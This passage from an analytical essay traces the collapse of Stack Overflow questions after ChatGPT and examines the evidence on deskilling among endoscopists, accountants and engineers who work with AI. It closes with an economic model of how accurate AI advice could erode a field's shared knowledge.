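|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
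| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Other published figures differ, partly because the database leaves out deleted questions and so changes over time. In August, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, and in October, Cornelißen found 1,175 for the same month. Deletion can't explain the difference for June, where the count rose from 1,076 in PPC Land's figures to 1,705 in Cornelißen's. Neither source explains the increase, so the count for any single month of 2026 may be off by several hundred, though this makes little difference to a fall of more than 99%.

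In January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly volume at about 300 questions. PPC Land counted 2,910 for the whole month, or about 94 a day, so Slashdot's figure probably covered only the first few days.

Deletion has also reduced the question counts for older months. *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) counted 674,425 questions in the five months before ChatGPT's release. The database now holds about 1.34 million questions for all of 2022, an average of about 557,000 per five months. If the five months before the release were typical of the year, roughly a sixth of their questions have since disappeared.

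All these figures count only new questions, not answers, edits or reading. People can still consult the archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Nearly half of the drop in questions had already happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the start of the decline to 2014, when moderators became quicker to close questions and remove those they considered poor. The annual totals suggest a slower start, since they peaked in 2016 at 2.18 million questions and stayed above 2 million until 2017. In April 2018, Stack Overflow executive Jay Hanlon publicly acknowledged that too many people found the site hostile or elitist.

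Stack Overflow's founders wanted every question to remain useful to later readers, so moderators closed duplicates and linked to the earlier answer. This probably made the archive better for readers and models, but it discouraged newcomers. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

The earlier decline was still far too slow to explain the later collapse. Between 2016 and 2022, the site went from about 110,000 posts a week (questions and answers together) to about 60,000, so the weekly count fell by about 7,000 each year. At that rate, it would have had about 32,000 posts a week in late 2026, a little over half its level when ChatGPT appeared. Instead, by late 2026 it was getting fewer than 1,000 questions a month.

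Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in the summer of 2023, after the company told them to stop flagging AI-generated content. Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the site's later decline therefore cannot be attributed to generative AI alone. Once a site like this starts to decline, it can also keep declining, because people have less reason to ask questions after the people who used to answer them have left.

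### Comparing Stack Overflow with four other sites

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, to isolate ChatGPT's effect. Two were for university-level and research-level mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

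The study uses difference-in-differences, which measures how much more Stack Overflow changed than the comparison sites did. Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, or to 67% of their earlier level. If the other sites kept 89% of their posts over the same period, then Stack Overflow had 0.67/0.89, or about 75%, of the posts it would have had by following their trend, a relative fall of 25%. Anything that affected all five sites equally, such as a holiday, cancels out.

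The researchers applied this to weekly data with the equation

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × D,

where D is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The site effect allows for some sites being larger than others, and the week effect absorbs whatever happened to all of them that week. The published estimate of β is −0.163, which means an average fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%, over the six months. The effect grew as people adopted ChatGPT and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

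Their 2023 preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, put the average fall at 16% and the later fall also at about 25%. It used data from 2019 onwards and gave each site its own straight-line trend, while the main published estimate starts in 2022 and omits those trends. The close agreement suggests these choices had little effect on the estimates.

The published standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24% for the average fall. For questions alone, the estimated fall was 10%, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too, which would make these estimates too low. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks.

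The comparison can't be extended past 2023 because capable models became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics, so the four sites no longer show what would have happened without AI. As a result, there is no comparable estimate for the steepest part of the decline. Surveys are consistent with developers turning to AI instead. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% reported visiting the site less for simple questions, while 16% reported visiting more often to check AI answers.

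### Which questions and which people went first

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in the votes that posts received. This suggests that ChatGPT did not take over only poor questions, since that should have raised the average quality of what remained. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time users, just over 20% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among those with more than 100. The experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking.

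Other researchers disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp drop among new users. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The studies cover different periods and define experience differently, so they may all be right.

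Han and colleagues studied questions posted from November 2020 to November 2025. They had a language model sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty, after checking it against 124 questions on which four human judges agreed. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from topics that had been common on the site toward rare ones. Across 30 programming languages, the number of questions ended about 80% below the earlier trend, and the most discussed languages generally had the largest declines.

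Stack Overflow's head of community, in a reply to reports of the site's death quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), wrote that developers report asking more advanced questions. But even if the share of advanced questions has grown, their number can still have fallen, because the total is much smaller. If Python's proportions hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,000 in December 2025.

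Han and colleagues also conclude that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in well-covered subjects, though this is less certain than their other results. Users label questions with tags. Under common tags, the share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points per week after ChatGPT's release. The extra drop was nearly as large under rare tags, at 0.11 points per week, but those tags have so few questions that their drop could be due to chance.

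A model loses little when programmers stop asking easy questions about an old subject, because the archive already has many explanations of, for example, how to write a loop in Python. But it has none for a new library (a package of ready-made code that other programmers build on), so even easy questions about the library are new.

### Signs of model text in the remaining answers

Some of the answers people still post may not be new data from experts. Five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written by it, because they read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Many other sites in the Stack Exchange network announced similar rules.

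In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) looked for signs of model-written text in 3.8 million answers from 170 Stack Exchange sites, dated from 2019 to March 2024. Liu left out Stack Overflow because it would have dominated the results. The study tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, their frequency was about 14% above its earlier trend. For comparison, Liu drew up 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and the largest rise among those lists was about 7%.

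This does not mean that models wrote 14% of the answers. Before ChatGPT, only 5.6% of answers contained any of the 56 words, so a small number of additional answers containing them could produce the rise. People may also have picked up the words from reading model output.

The increase varied widely between sites. On the third of sites where people had edited their answers least, the words became about 29% more common relative to similar ordinary words, while on the most edited third they did not increase. The difference depended on how often authors revised their own answers, and corrections by other people had little effect. Authors who maintain their answers may have less use for a model, but Liu had no data on who used one and could not test this.

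The largest increases were on small sites about particular products, such as the online store software Magento. Those sites may be among the few public sources on these minor products, so a developer looking for recent human answers may find the most doubtful ones there. If the same has happened on Stack Overflow, its last few hundred questions a month are less useful as training data than you would expect from their number.

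### An archive cannot follow change

Keeping the old answers in the training data is a good defence against degradation, as the experiments with accumulated data showed. Stack Overflow has 24 million questions, so model developers don't need to replace human explanations of Python with model-written ones.

But an archive can be perfectly preserved and still become wrong. Suppose that 3% of the answers that are still correct stop being correct each year, because a function changes its name or a security rule makes the old method unsafe. After ten years the share that remains correct is

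0.97^10 ≈ 0.74.

In Le's formula, this is the case where copying loses nothing (σ = 1), no fresh data arrives (φ = 0) and the world changes at a rate of u = 0.03. If fresh answers instead cover a random fifth of the subjects each year, the share of correct answers settles at about 89%. If 20% of correct answers fail each year rather than 3%, as might happen with a new, fast-changing library, an archive that nobody updates is right only 11% of the time after ten years.

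These figures cover only questions already asked. Suppose that each year, questions about software released after the archive closed replace 5% of the remaining questions about older software. After ten years, the archive would cover about 60% of what programmers ask. If 74% of its answers to those questions were still correct, it would correctly answer about 44% of all questions. A test built from the archive would not reveal the problem, because its answer key would be out of date in the same way.

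Suppose a library called Tern, released in 2027, reads dates from spreadsheets. On computers set to British English it sometimes swaps the day and the month, a fault its documentation doesn't mention. In 2014 a user would have asked about a fault like this on Stack Overflow, and someone would have replied with the setting that fixes it. A year later a comment might have added that version 3 renamed the setting. In 2027 the user asks a coding agent, which tries several fixes until one works. This user is probably better off than in 2014, when a reply could take hours, but the next user's agent has to start again. The training data for a later model, if drawn from public text, would include Tern's documentation but no record of the fault.

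### Models and recently changed libraries

Tests of earlier models support part of this argument. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reviews several. In a test with eight Python libraries, 25% to 38% of the models' uses of library functions involved deprecated ones, which the makers had advised programmers to stop using. In GitChameleon 2.0, which tests whether models can write code for a stated version of a library, leading models succeeded 48% to 51% of the time. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites LibEvolutionEval, a test in which models were less accurate on recently released versions that the training data barely covered.

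Giving a model current documentation helps, but not always by much. In one test on Rust functions the model had not seen, the documentation raised success rates by up to 13.5%. *When LLMs Lag Behind* points out that a model may still follow its training when the documentation contradicts it.

The failure rates are probably lower now. The two papers date from April and May 2026, and some of the results they cite come from much older models such as GPT-4o. Current models program far better, and a coding agent can install the new version, read the error message and try again. The tests also don't show how much of the models' trouble with recent changes public answers on Stack Overflow would have prevented, because the training data has less of everything about a recent version, including example code.

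### Who can see the replacements

The usual reply is that models no longer need the site because they can learn from other records of programming. Such records exist, but most are less public than the site was:

| Source | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and open-source code | How the makers meant the software to work, and how they built it | Anyone |
| Running the code | Whether a particular attempt works | Whoever runs it |
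| Chats with a model | The user's problem, the model's answers and sometimes the outcome | The user, the model's operator and perhaps an employer |
| Company knowledge bases | Solutions that staff have recorded or approved | The company |
| Forums of open-source projects | Users' problems and the makers' replies | Usually anyone |

Documentation is the easiest replacement for Stack Overflow. It stays current if its makers update it, and machines can now read it directly. PPC Land reports that Google opened about 40 million documents to AI assistants and re-indexes them every 24 hours. But documentation covers only the problems its authors foresaw, and Tern's authors didn't know about the dates.

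Running the code can expose a fault that nobody foresaw, and developers can use automatic tests as a training signal without a human-written answer. But the test has to check for the right thing. A program that swaps 3 April and 4 March runs without an error. Code can also work as intended while relying on a version of a library with known security holes, which is the subject of *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*.

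Private chats come closest to what Stack Overflow recorded. They contain real users' problems, often with the failing code and the error message, and they probably far outnumber the questions ever posted on the site. If an agent ran a test, the log may also show which fix worked. An AI developer could learn about Tern's dates within days of the release if its customer terms allow training on these logs.

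Conversations with chatbots are still model-influenced data, and they lack Stack Overflow's votes. A user who stops replying may have solved the problem or given up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also warn that the owner of a popular model can learn from conversations its rivals can't see, while the public data that everyone could use shrinks.

Access to the old public data has also narrowed. Volunteers now publish copies of the network's posts because the official release on the Internet Archive has ended, according to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025). The company sells data licences and a private knowledge base for businesses. It has also launched a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share and verify solutions. The next agent might then not have to work out Tern's dates again, but most of the content would presumably be synthetic,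 so its value would depend on how well the agents check each other.

Programmers can still keep some of this knowledge public with little effort. Cornelißen suggests asking in the forums of open-source projects, where both people and models can find the reply later. Mistakes are also easier to find in public. On Stack Overflow, anyone who tried a wrong answer could post a warning underneath it. In private chats, a thousand people can get the same wrong answer about Tern, and only the model's operator can notice the pattern.

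## Endoscopists and accountants who worked with automation

Many programmers who stopped posting on Stack Overflow still write software, and a company could hire some of them to correct its model, but only if they could still program unaided. Deskilling is the decline of a practitioner's unaided ability after working with automation. A deskilled practitioner may keep the job and the legal responsibility for the result but lose the ability to notice a model's mistakes.

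Researchers have found mixed evidence of deskilling among doctors who search for growths in the bowel. A study of an accounting firm describes more fully how people lose a skill without noticing, but it covered only a few people.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths known as polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. During the examination, detection software marks anything in the camera's picture that looks like a polyp.

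*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, when the same doctors were using it on other days. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

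The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days without it. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

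Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less focused without them. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an earlier experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while the software was on. They think doctors may be waiting for the software's marks instead of searching the bowel wall themselves.

The rate fell much more among the five women endoscopists, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose fall from 25.2% to 22.4% could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been 26.4%, so they account for about two thirds of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, so the ones the doctors no longer found were probably less dangerous.

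### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even with the first 100 at each centre excluded. Busier doctors may search less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for polyps.

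The results from days with the software are also hard to interpret. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which detection software raised the rate by about 8 points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The doctors may also have stopped searching for themselves even when the software was on.

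The patients changed somewhat. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. When the researchers adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, the estimated effect barely changed.

Budzyń and colleagues also consider regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest rates before the software was introduced had the largest falls, as regression to the mean would predict. But it should also have raised the rates at the two weaker centres, and those fell slightly too.

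The researchers acknowledge most of these problems in their paper, but argue that such experienced doctors are unlikely to have changed much within a few months for unrelated reasons. In their December 2025 reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work as "hypothesis-generating" and say that trials must determine whether the effect is real. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise treats the result as an early signal, and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

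### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

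| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Three of the six experienced doctors did better than at the start and three did worse.

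Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because of when they measured. The Polish doctors were using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling could wear off once a doctor has to search unaided again.

There are other possible reasons. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it, and people who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and much of the Polish fall may have been in those. And the result for the experienced doctors doesn't rule out a real decline, since its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

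A larger Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues observed a hospital that had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Its doctors worked both with and without the software over the same three years, so the timing that might explain the Norwegian result doesn't apply here. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived got better at unaided examinations, while the others stayed about the same.

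Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, and the study had no group that never used the software, so its results can't separate the effect of experience from any benefit of working with the software. The study might also have missed a short dip like the one in Poland. Still, it is good evidence that years of mixed practice need not make doctors worse.

In the Japanese results, doctors found nearly twice as many cancers without the software as with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the software was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed.

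The reply reports 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it. It also reports 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, but the percentages it gives for them, 4.6% and 3.0%, make the gap look much larger. These percentages don't fit two groups of 2,356 patients, but they would make sense as shares of all the adenomas found. Per patient, the two groups had nearly the same number of high-grade adenomas, so only the difference in cancers remains to be explained.

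Some doctors may learn from the software. The reply cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues reporting that trainees who began with detection software performed better in later colonoscopies. Go players have also improved with the help of AI. The colonoscopy studies make it plausible that some doctors search less well on their own while they regularly use the software, but do not establish that this is common or lasting.

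### Lesions that never reach the laboratory

According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, developers train detection software on large collections of colonoscopy images and video in which people have marked the polyps. If a doctor removes a polyp, a laboratory examines the tissue and determines whether it was an adenoma. The laboratory result doesn't depend on how well the doctor or the software spots polyps, so it can correct a false alarm from either.

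It can't correct a miss, because a polyp that nobody notices stays in the patient. If developers take their labels from the doctor's record, the video of that polyp enters the training data as healthy bowel. Misses are common even without deskilling. The same review estimates that endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of flat ones.

Suppose 100 patients each have one flat adenoma, and the software marks 70 of them. A doctor who searches independently would see 60% of all the adenomas, including 60% of the 30 that the software misses, so together they would find 88. The next model can learn most from the 18 that only the doctor found. That number would fall to about 14 if the doctor's own detection rate fell by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in Poland, and to zero if the doctor looked only at what the software marked.

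In all three cases, the laboratory would confirm every adenoma the doctor removed, so its results would not reveal a problem. But in the third case, only the adenomas that the old model could already find would be labeled as adenomas in the new training data, and the other 30 would be labeled as healthy tissue. None of the colonoscopy studies retrained a detector on later records, so nobody has shown that this happens in practice.

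Good software can also improve the data. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* describes trials of tandem colonoscopy, in which each patient has two consecutive examinations and anything found only in the second counts as a miss in the first. Doctors missed fewer adenomas with the software, and each extra one they removed could become a confirmed example for training a later model. A hospital could also use tandem examinations on a small sample of patients to learn what its doctors and software miss, although a polyp missed in both examinations would still go uncounted.

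Video marked before the software arrived should also remain useful until cameras change substantially, because adenomas look much the same now as they did then. A detector therefore depends less on today's doctors than a contract model does on today's lawyers, who have to follow changes in the law.

In another letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors regularly work or do simulations with the software off to preserve their skills. They also want hospitals to track doctors' performance separately with and without the software. They argue that it can be reasonable for doctors to practise a task less once software does it reliably, as long as they can still act when the software is absent or wrong.

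Records from these periods would be useful as training data because the software would not be marking the doctor's screen. But if the Polish result is right, they would differ from records made before the software was introduced, because a doctor who relies on it for the rest of the week may search less thoroughly on the day it is off. Developers who want new expert data may therefore need to know whether the model was running and how much the expert practices without it.

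### Accountants who forgot a task

Accountants at a Northern European firm depended on automation far more completely. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm under the pseudonym AccComp. AccComp kept accounts for other companies, including records of fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over several years, which is called depreciation. The country's accounting and tax rules can give different amounts of depreciation, and accountants have to track the difference from year to year.

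In 2008, AccComp bought software that did this automatically. The software followed rules, which its maker updated whenever the law changed, rather than imitating experts. It could not degrade by learning from its own output, so the case shows how people can lose the ability to correct a system that is working well.

The software's reports were reliable. The tax agency had often queried the accountants' reports, but now it rarely did. When it did, one accountant pasted in the reply that the software suggested. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom looked at the explanations. Some had little reason to study new tax rules that the software already applied, and one recalled paying no attention during internal training.

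AccComp's managers had tried to prevent this. They made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses on the rules and teaching the others. But they only encouraged the others to attend and never tested what they knew. The work was faster and had fewer errors than before, so neither the managers nor the accountants had any sign that something was wrong.

In 2015, the firm replaced several systems with one that could not do these calculations. Managers had not realized how much the accountants depended on the old software, and the accountant responsible for training the others soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency asked about mismatched figures in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old software had always recorded them. One accountant said they hadn't even known it needed doing. The firm had to bring in consultants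 from the software's maker to find and correct the errors.

The accountants then had to learn the task again. They worked backwards from old client files to find out how the software had reached its figures, and they studied its manual and the tax rules. AccComp made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write instructions for future use. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change. The firm later automated some of the repetitive work again, but tried to make sure more of its staff understood it.

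This recovery depended on people who had kept the skill. The software's maker still employed specialists, outside teachers offered courses, and the head of the accountants' unit knew the subject well. Recovery would be harder in a field where nearly everyone had relied on the same kind of system for years, especially if the system had learned from practitioners and its maker employed few specialists.

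The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Most of what they described had happened years earlier, and nobody tested their ability before or after. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) puts the accountants' dependence on automation at more than a decade, but it was seven years according to the dates in the 2023 paper. Still, clients and the tax agency found errors, which confirms that the accountants could no longer do the whole task correctly.

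However, two of the accountants had joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the harder cases. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count both forgetting a skill and failing to develop it as skill erosion. The two may need different remedies, since someone who once knew a task can refresh their knowledge, while someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning.

### Engineers learning a new library

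Shen and Tamkin tested how AI affects learning in a 2026 trial for the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The researchers randomly gave half the engineers an AI assistant that could write the code. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, then took a quiz on it without AI.

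Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who had worked without it scored 67%. Anthropic describes the first score as 17% lower, but it is 17 percentage points lower, or about 25%. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. People need this skill to correct a model, and DevClass (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that supervising capable AI gets harder if people's own abilities are weaker.

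The trial measured learning, not the loss of an existing skill, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. People who used the assistant learned less in about half an hour, but the trial didn't test whether an engineer who had used Trio for ten years would get worse at it by working with AI. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial also can't show whether the gap would last. The result is only indirect evidence about the colonoscopy doctors, who had decades of experience, and applies more directly to people entering a field.

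Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. The engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the more capable or curious ones may have preferred to ask questions.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The help may not explain the whole difference, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. But people's results with AI consistently overestimated how well they later did without it. An employer who sees only work done with a model could likewise overestimate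 workers' ability to correct the model.

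## An economic model of why fewer people might learn a field

An engineer who lets an AI assistant write code may lose little by doing so. But people who work out a problem themselves often learn something that later helps others, so others also lose when people stop doing this. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of this idea in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, AI advice can help everyone who takes it and still leave everyone worse off in the long run.

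The model is purely theoretical. It shows that a field's shared knowledge could collapse under certain conditions, but nobody has measured whether those conditions hold. There is more evidence on the related question of whether employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do.

### How study adds to shared knowledge

To treat a patient well, a doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of the patient's symptoms and history. Studying a difficult case improves both. The doctor benefits mainly from understanding the patient, but what they learn about the disease can help other doctors.

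In the model, each person faces one such decision and chooses how hard to study for it. A new group then takes over and inherits the general knowledge. The main variables are:

- X: the community's general knowledge. This is a precision, meaning one divided by the variance of the error in people's estimates, so a higher X means better estimates.
- Y: the precision of a person's knowledge of their own situation.
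- e: the person's effort.
- A: the precision of the AI's advice about that situation.
- I: the number of people who pool what they learn.

Study and AI advice both add to Y:

Y = what the person already knew + b × e + A,

where b is a constant. General knowledge changes from one group to the next according to

1/(next X) = 1/(X + c × I × e) + Σ²,

where c is another constant and Σ² measures how fast the world changes. Suppose X is 4, the group's study adds 1, and Σ² is 0.05. Study raises the precision to 5, which means a variance of 0.2. Changes in the world then bring the variance up to 0.25, so X is back at 4. If study had added only 0.5, X would have fallen to about 3.7.

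A decision succeeds fully only if the person's estimates of the general facts and of their own situation are both close enough to the truth. The chance of this is G(X) × G(Y), where X and Y are the precision of the two estimates and G rises with precision. Because the two chances multiply, good advice about a patient does little for a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. People therefore study harder when general knowledge is high. They study less when the AI is accurate, because it already provides much of what they would have learned by studying.

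There are so many people that one person's study makes no noticeable difference to X. Each person considers only the benefit to their own decision, so everyone studies less than would be best for the group. This is true even without AI, but accurate AI advice makes it worse.

### When general knowledge falls to zero

Whether X can collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The critical elasticity in this model is 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%.

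When general knowledge, X, is very small, the study needed to maintain it is proportional to X². The study people do is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, a tenth as much general knowledge takes a hundredth as much study to maintain, but people do only a thousandth as much. Once knowledge has fallen low enough, it therefore keeps falling.

If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers X, but no finite level of accuracy reduces it to zero. If the elasticity is above 4, X falls to zero once it is below a tipping point, and more accurate AI raises that tipping point. In that case, sufficiently accurate AI drives X to zero from any starting level.

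An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used the same term for a different process. In its model, AI makes typical answers cheaper to obtain than unusual ones, so people look at a narrower range of knowledge. A 20% discount on AI answers in the model left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they were without the discount.

### A simplified example with numbers

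The following version is much simpler than the original and uses invented numbers, but it behaves in a similar way. Let k be the share of a field's general knowledge that people currently have, and a the chance that the AI is right about a person's own situation. If the AI is wrong, the person's own study finds the answer with probability e, at a cost of e^1.5/1.5. The expected net benefit is

k × (a + (1 − a) × e) − e^1.5/1.5,

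and the effort that maximizes it is e = (k × (1 − a))². In each round, 9% of what people know goes out of date, and study recovers a share e of whatever is missing:

next k = k − 0.09 × k + e × (1 − k).

Unless k starts below the tipping point, it settles at the level in the second column:

| AI accuracy (a) | Long-run general knowledge (k) | Tipping point | Effort (e) | Net benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
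| 0% (no AI) | 90% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.243 |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.272 |
| 31% | 75% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.277 |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.209 |
| Above 40% | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |

The net benefit first rises because the advice improves decisions and saves effort. It peaks at an accuracy of about 31%, after which the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain from better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that long-run benefit also has a single peak in their model, under a mild condition on how much people know about their situation beforehand. An elasticity of only 2 is enough for collapse here because knowledge decays by a different rule. The original's critical value of 4 depends on its particular formulas, so there is no reason to expect that exact number in a real profession.

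The example also shows why people study too little. With an AI that is right 25% of the time, people choose an effort of 0.36. If everyone chose 0.6, k would settle at 87% and the net benefit would rise from 0.272 to 0.299. But if only one person chose 0.6, k would stay at 80% and that person's net benefit would fall to 0.250.

If an AI with 50% accuracy arrives in a field that has never had one, the net benefit nearly doubles at once, from 0.243 to 0.480. General knowledge then starts to fall, but people remain better off than before for 17 rounds. From the 18th round on they are worse off, even though the AI's advice about their own situations is just as accurate as it was at the start.

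Better pooling would prevent this. If people shared what they learned well enough for the same study to recover twice as much, k would settle at 76% with this AI, and knowledge would collapse only if the AI's accuracy exceeded 58%. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of good pooling. In the original model, more pooling always increases long-run benefit, but with diminishing returns. The AI accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge. Programmers who move from Stack Overflow to private chats reduce pooling as well as effort.

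### A moratorium followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues also study a regulator who can add random errors to the AI's advice. In the best long-run policy they find, the regulator suppresses the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently allows it up to the most beneficial level of accuracy.

The table shows why a cap on accuracy may not be enough. If k has already fallen to 15%, capping accuracy at 31% comes too late because the tipping point at that accuracy is 25%. If the regulator removed the AI, the tipping point would fall to 10% and knowledge would recover. The regulator could bring back the capped AI once k had passed 25%.

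This argument depends on ignoring the harm done during the moratorium. Acemoglu and colleagues rank policies by average benefit over an infinite future, so losses during any finite period don't affect the ranking. Patients who would have had better treatment during the moratorium might reasonably object to ranking policies this way.

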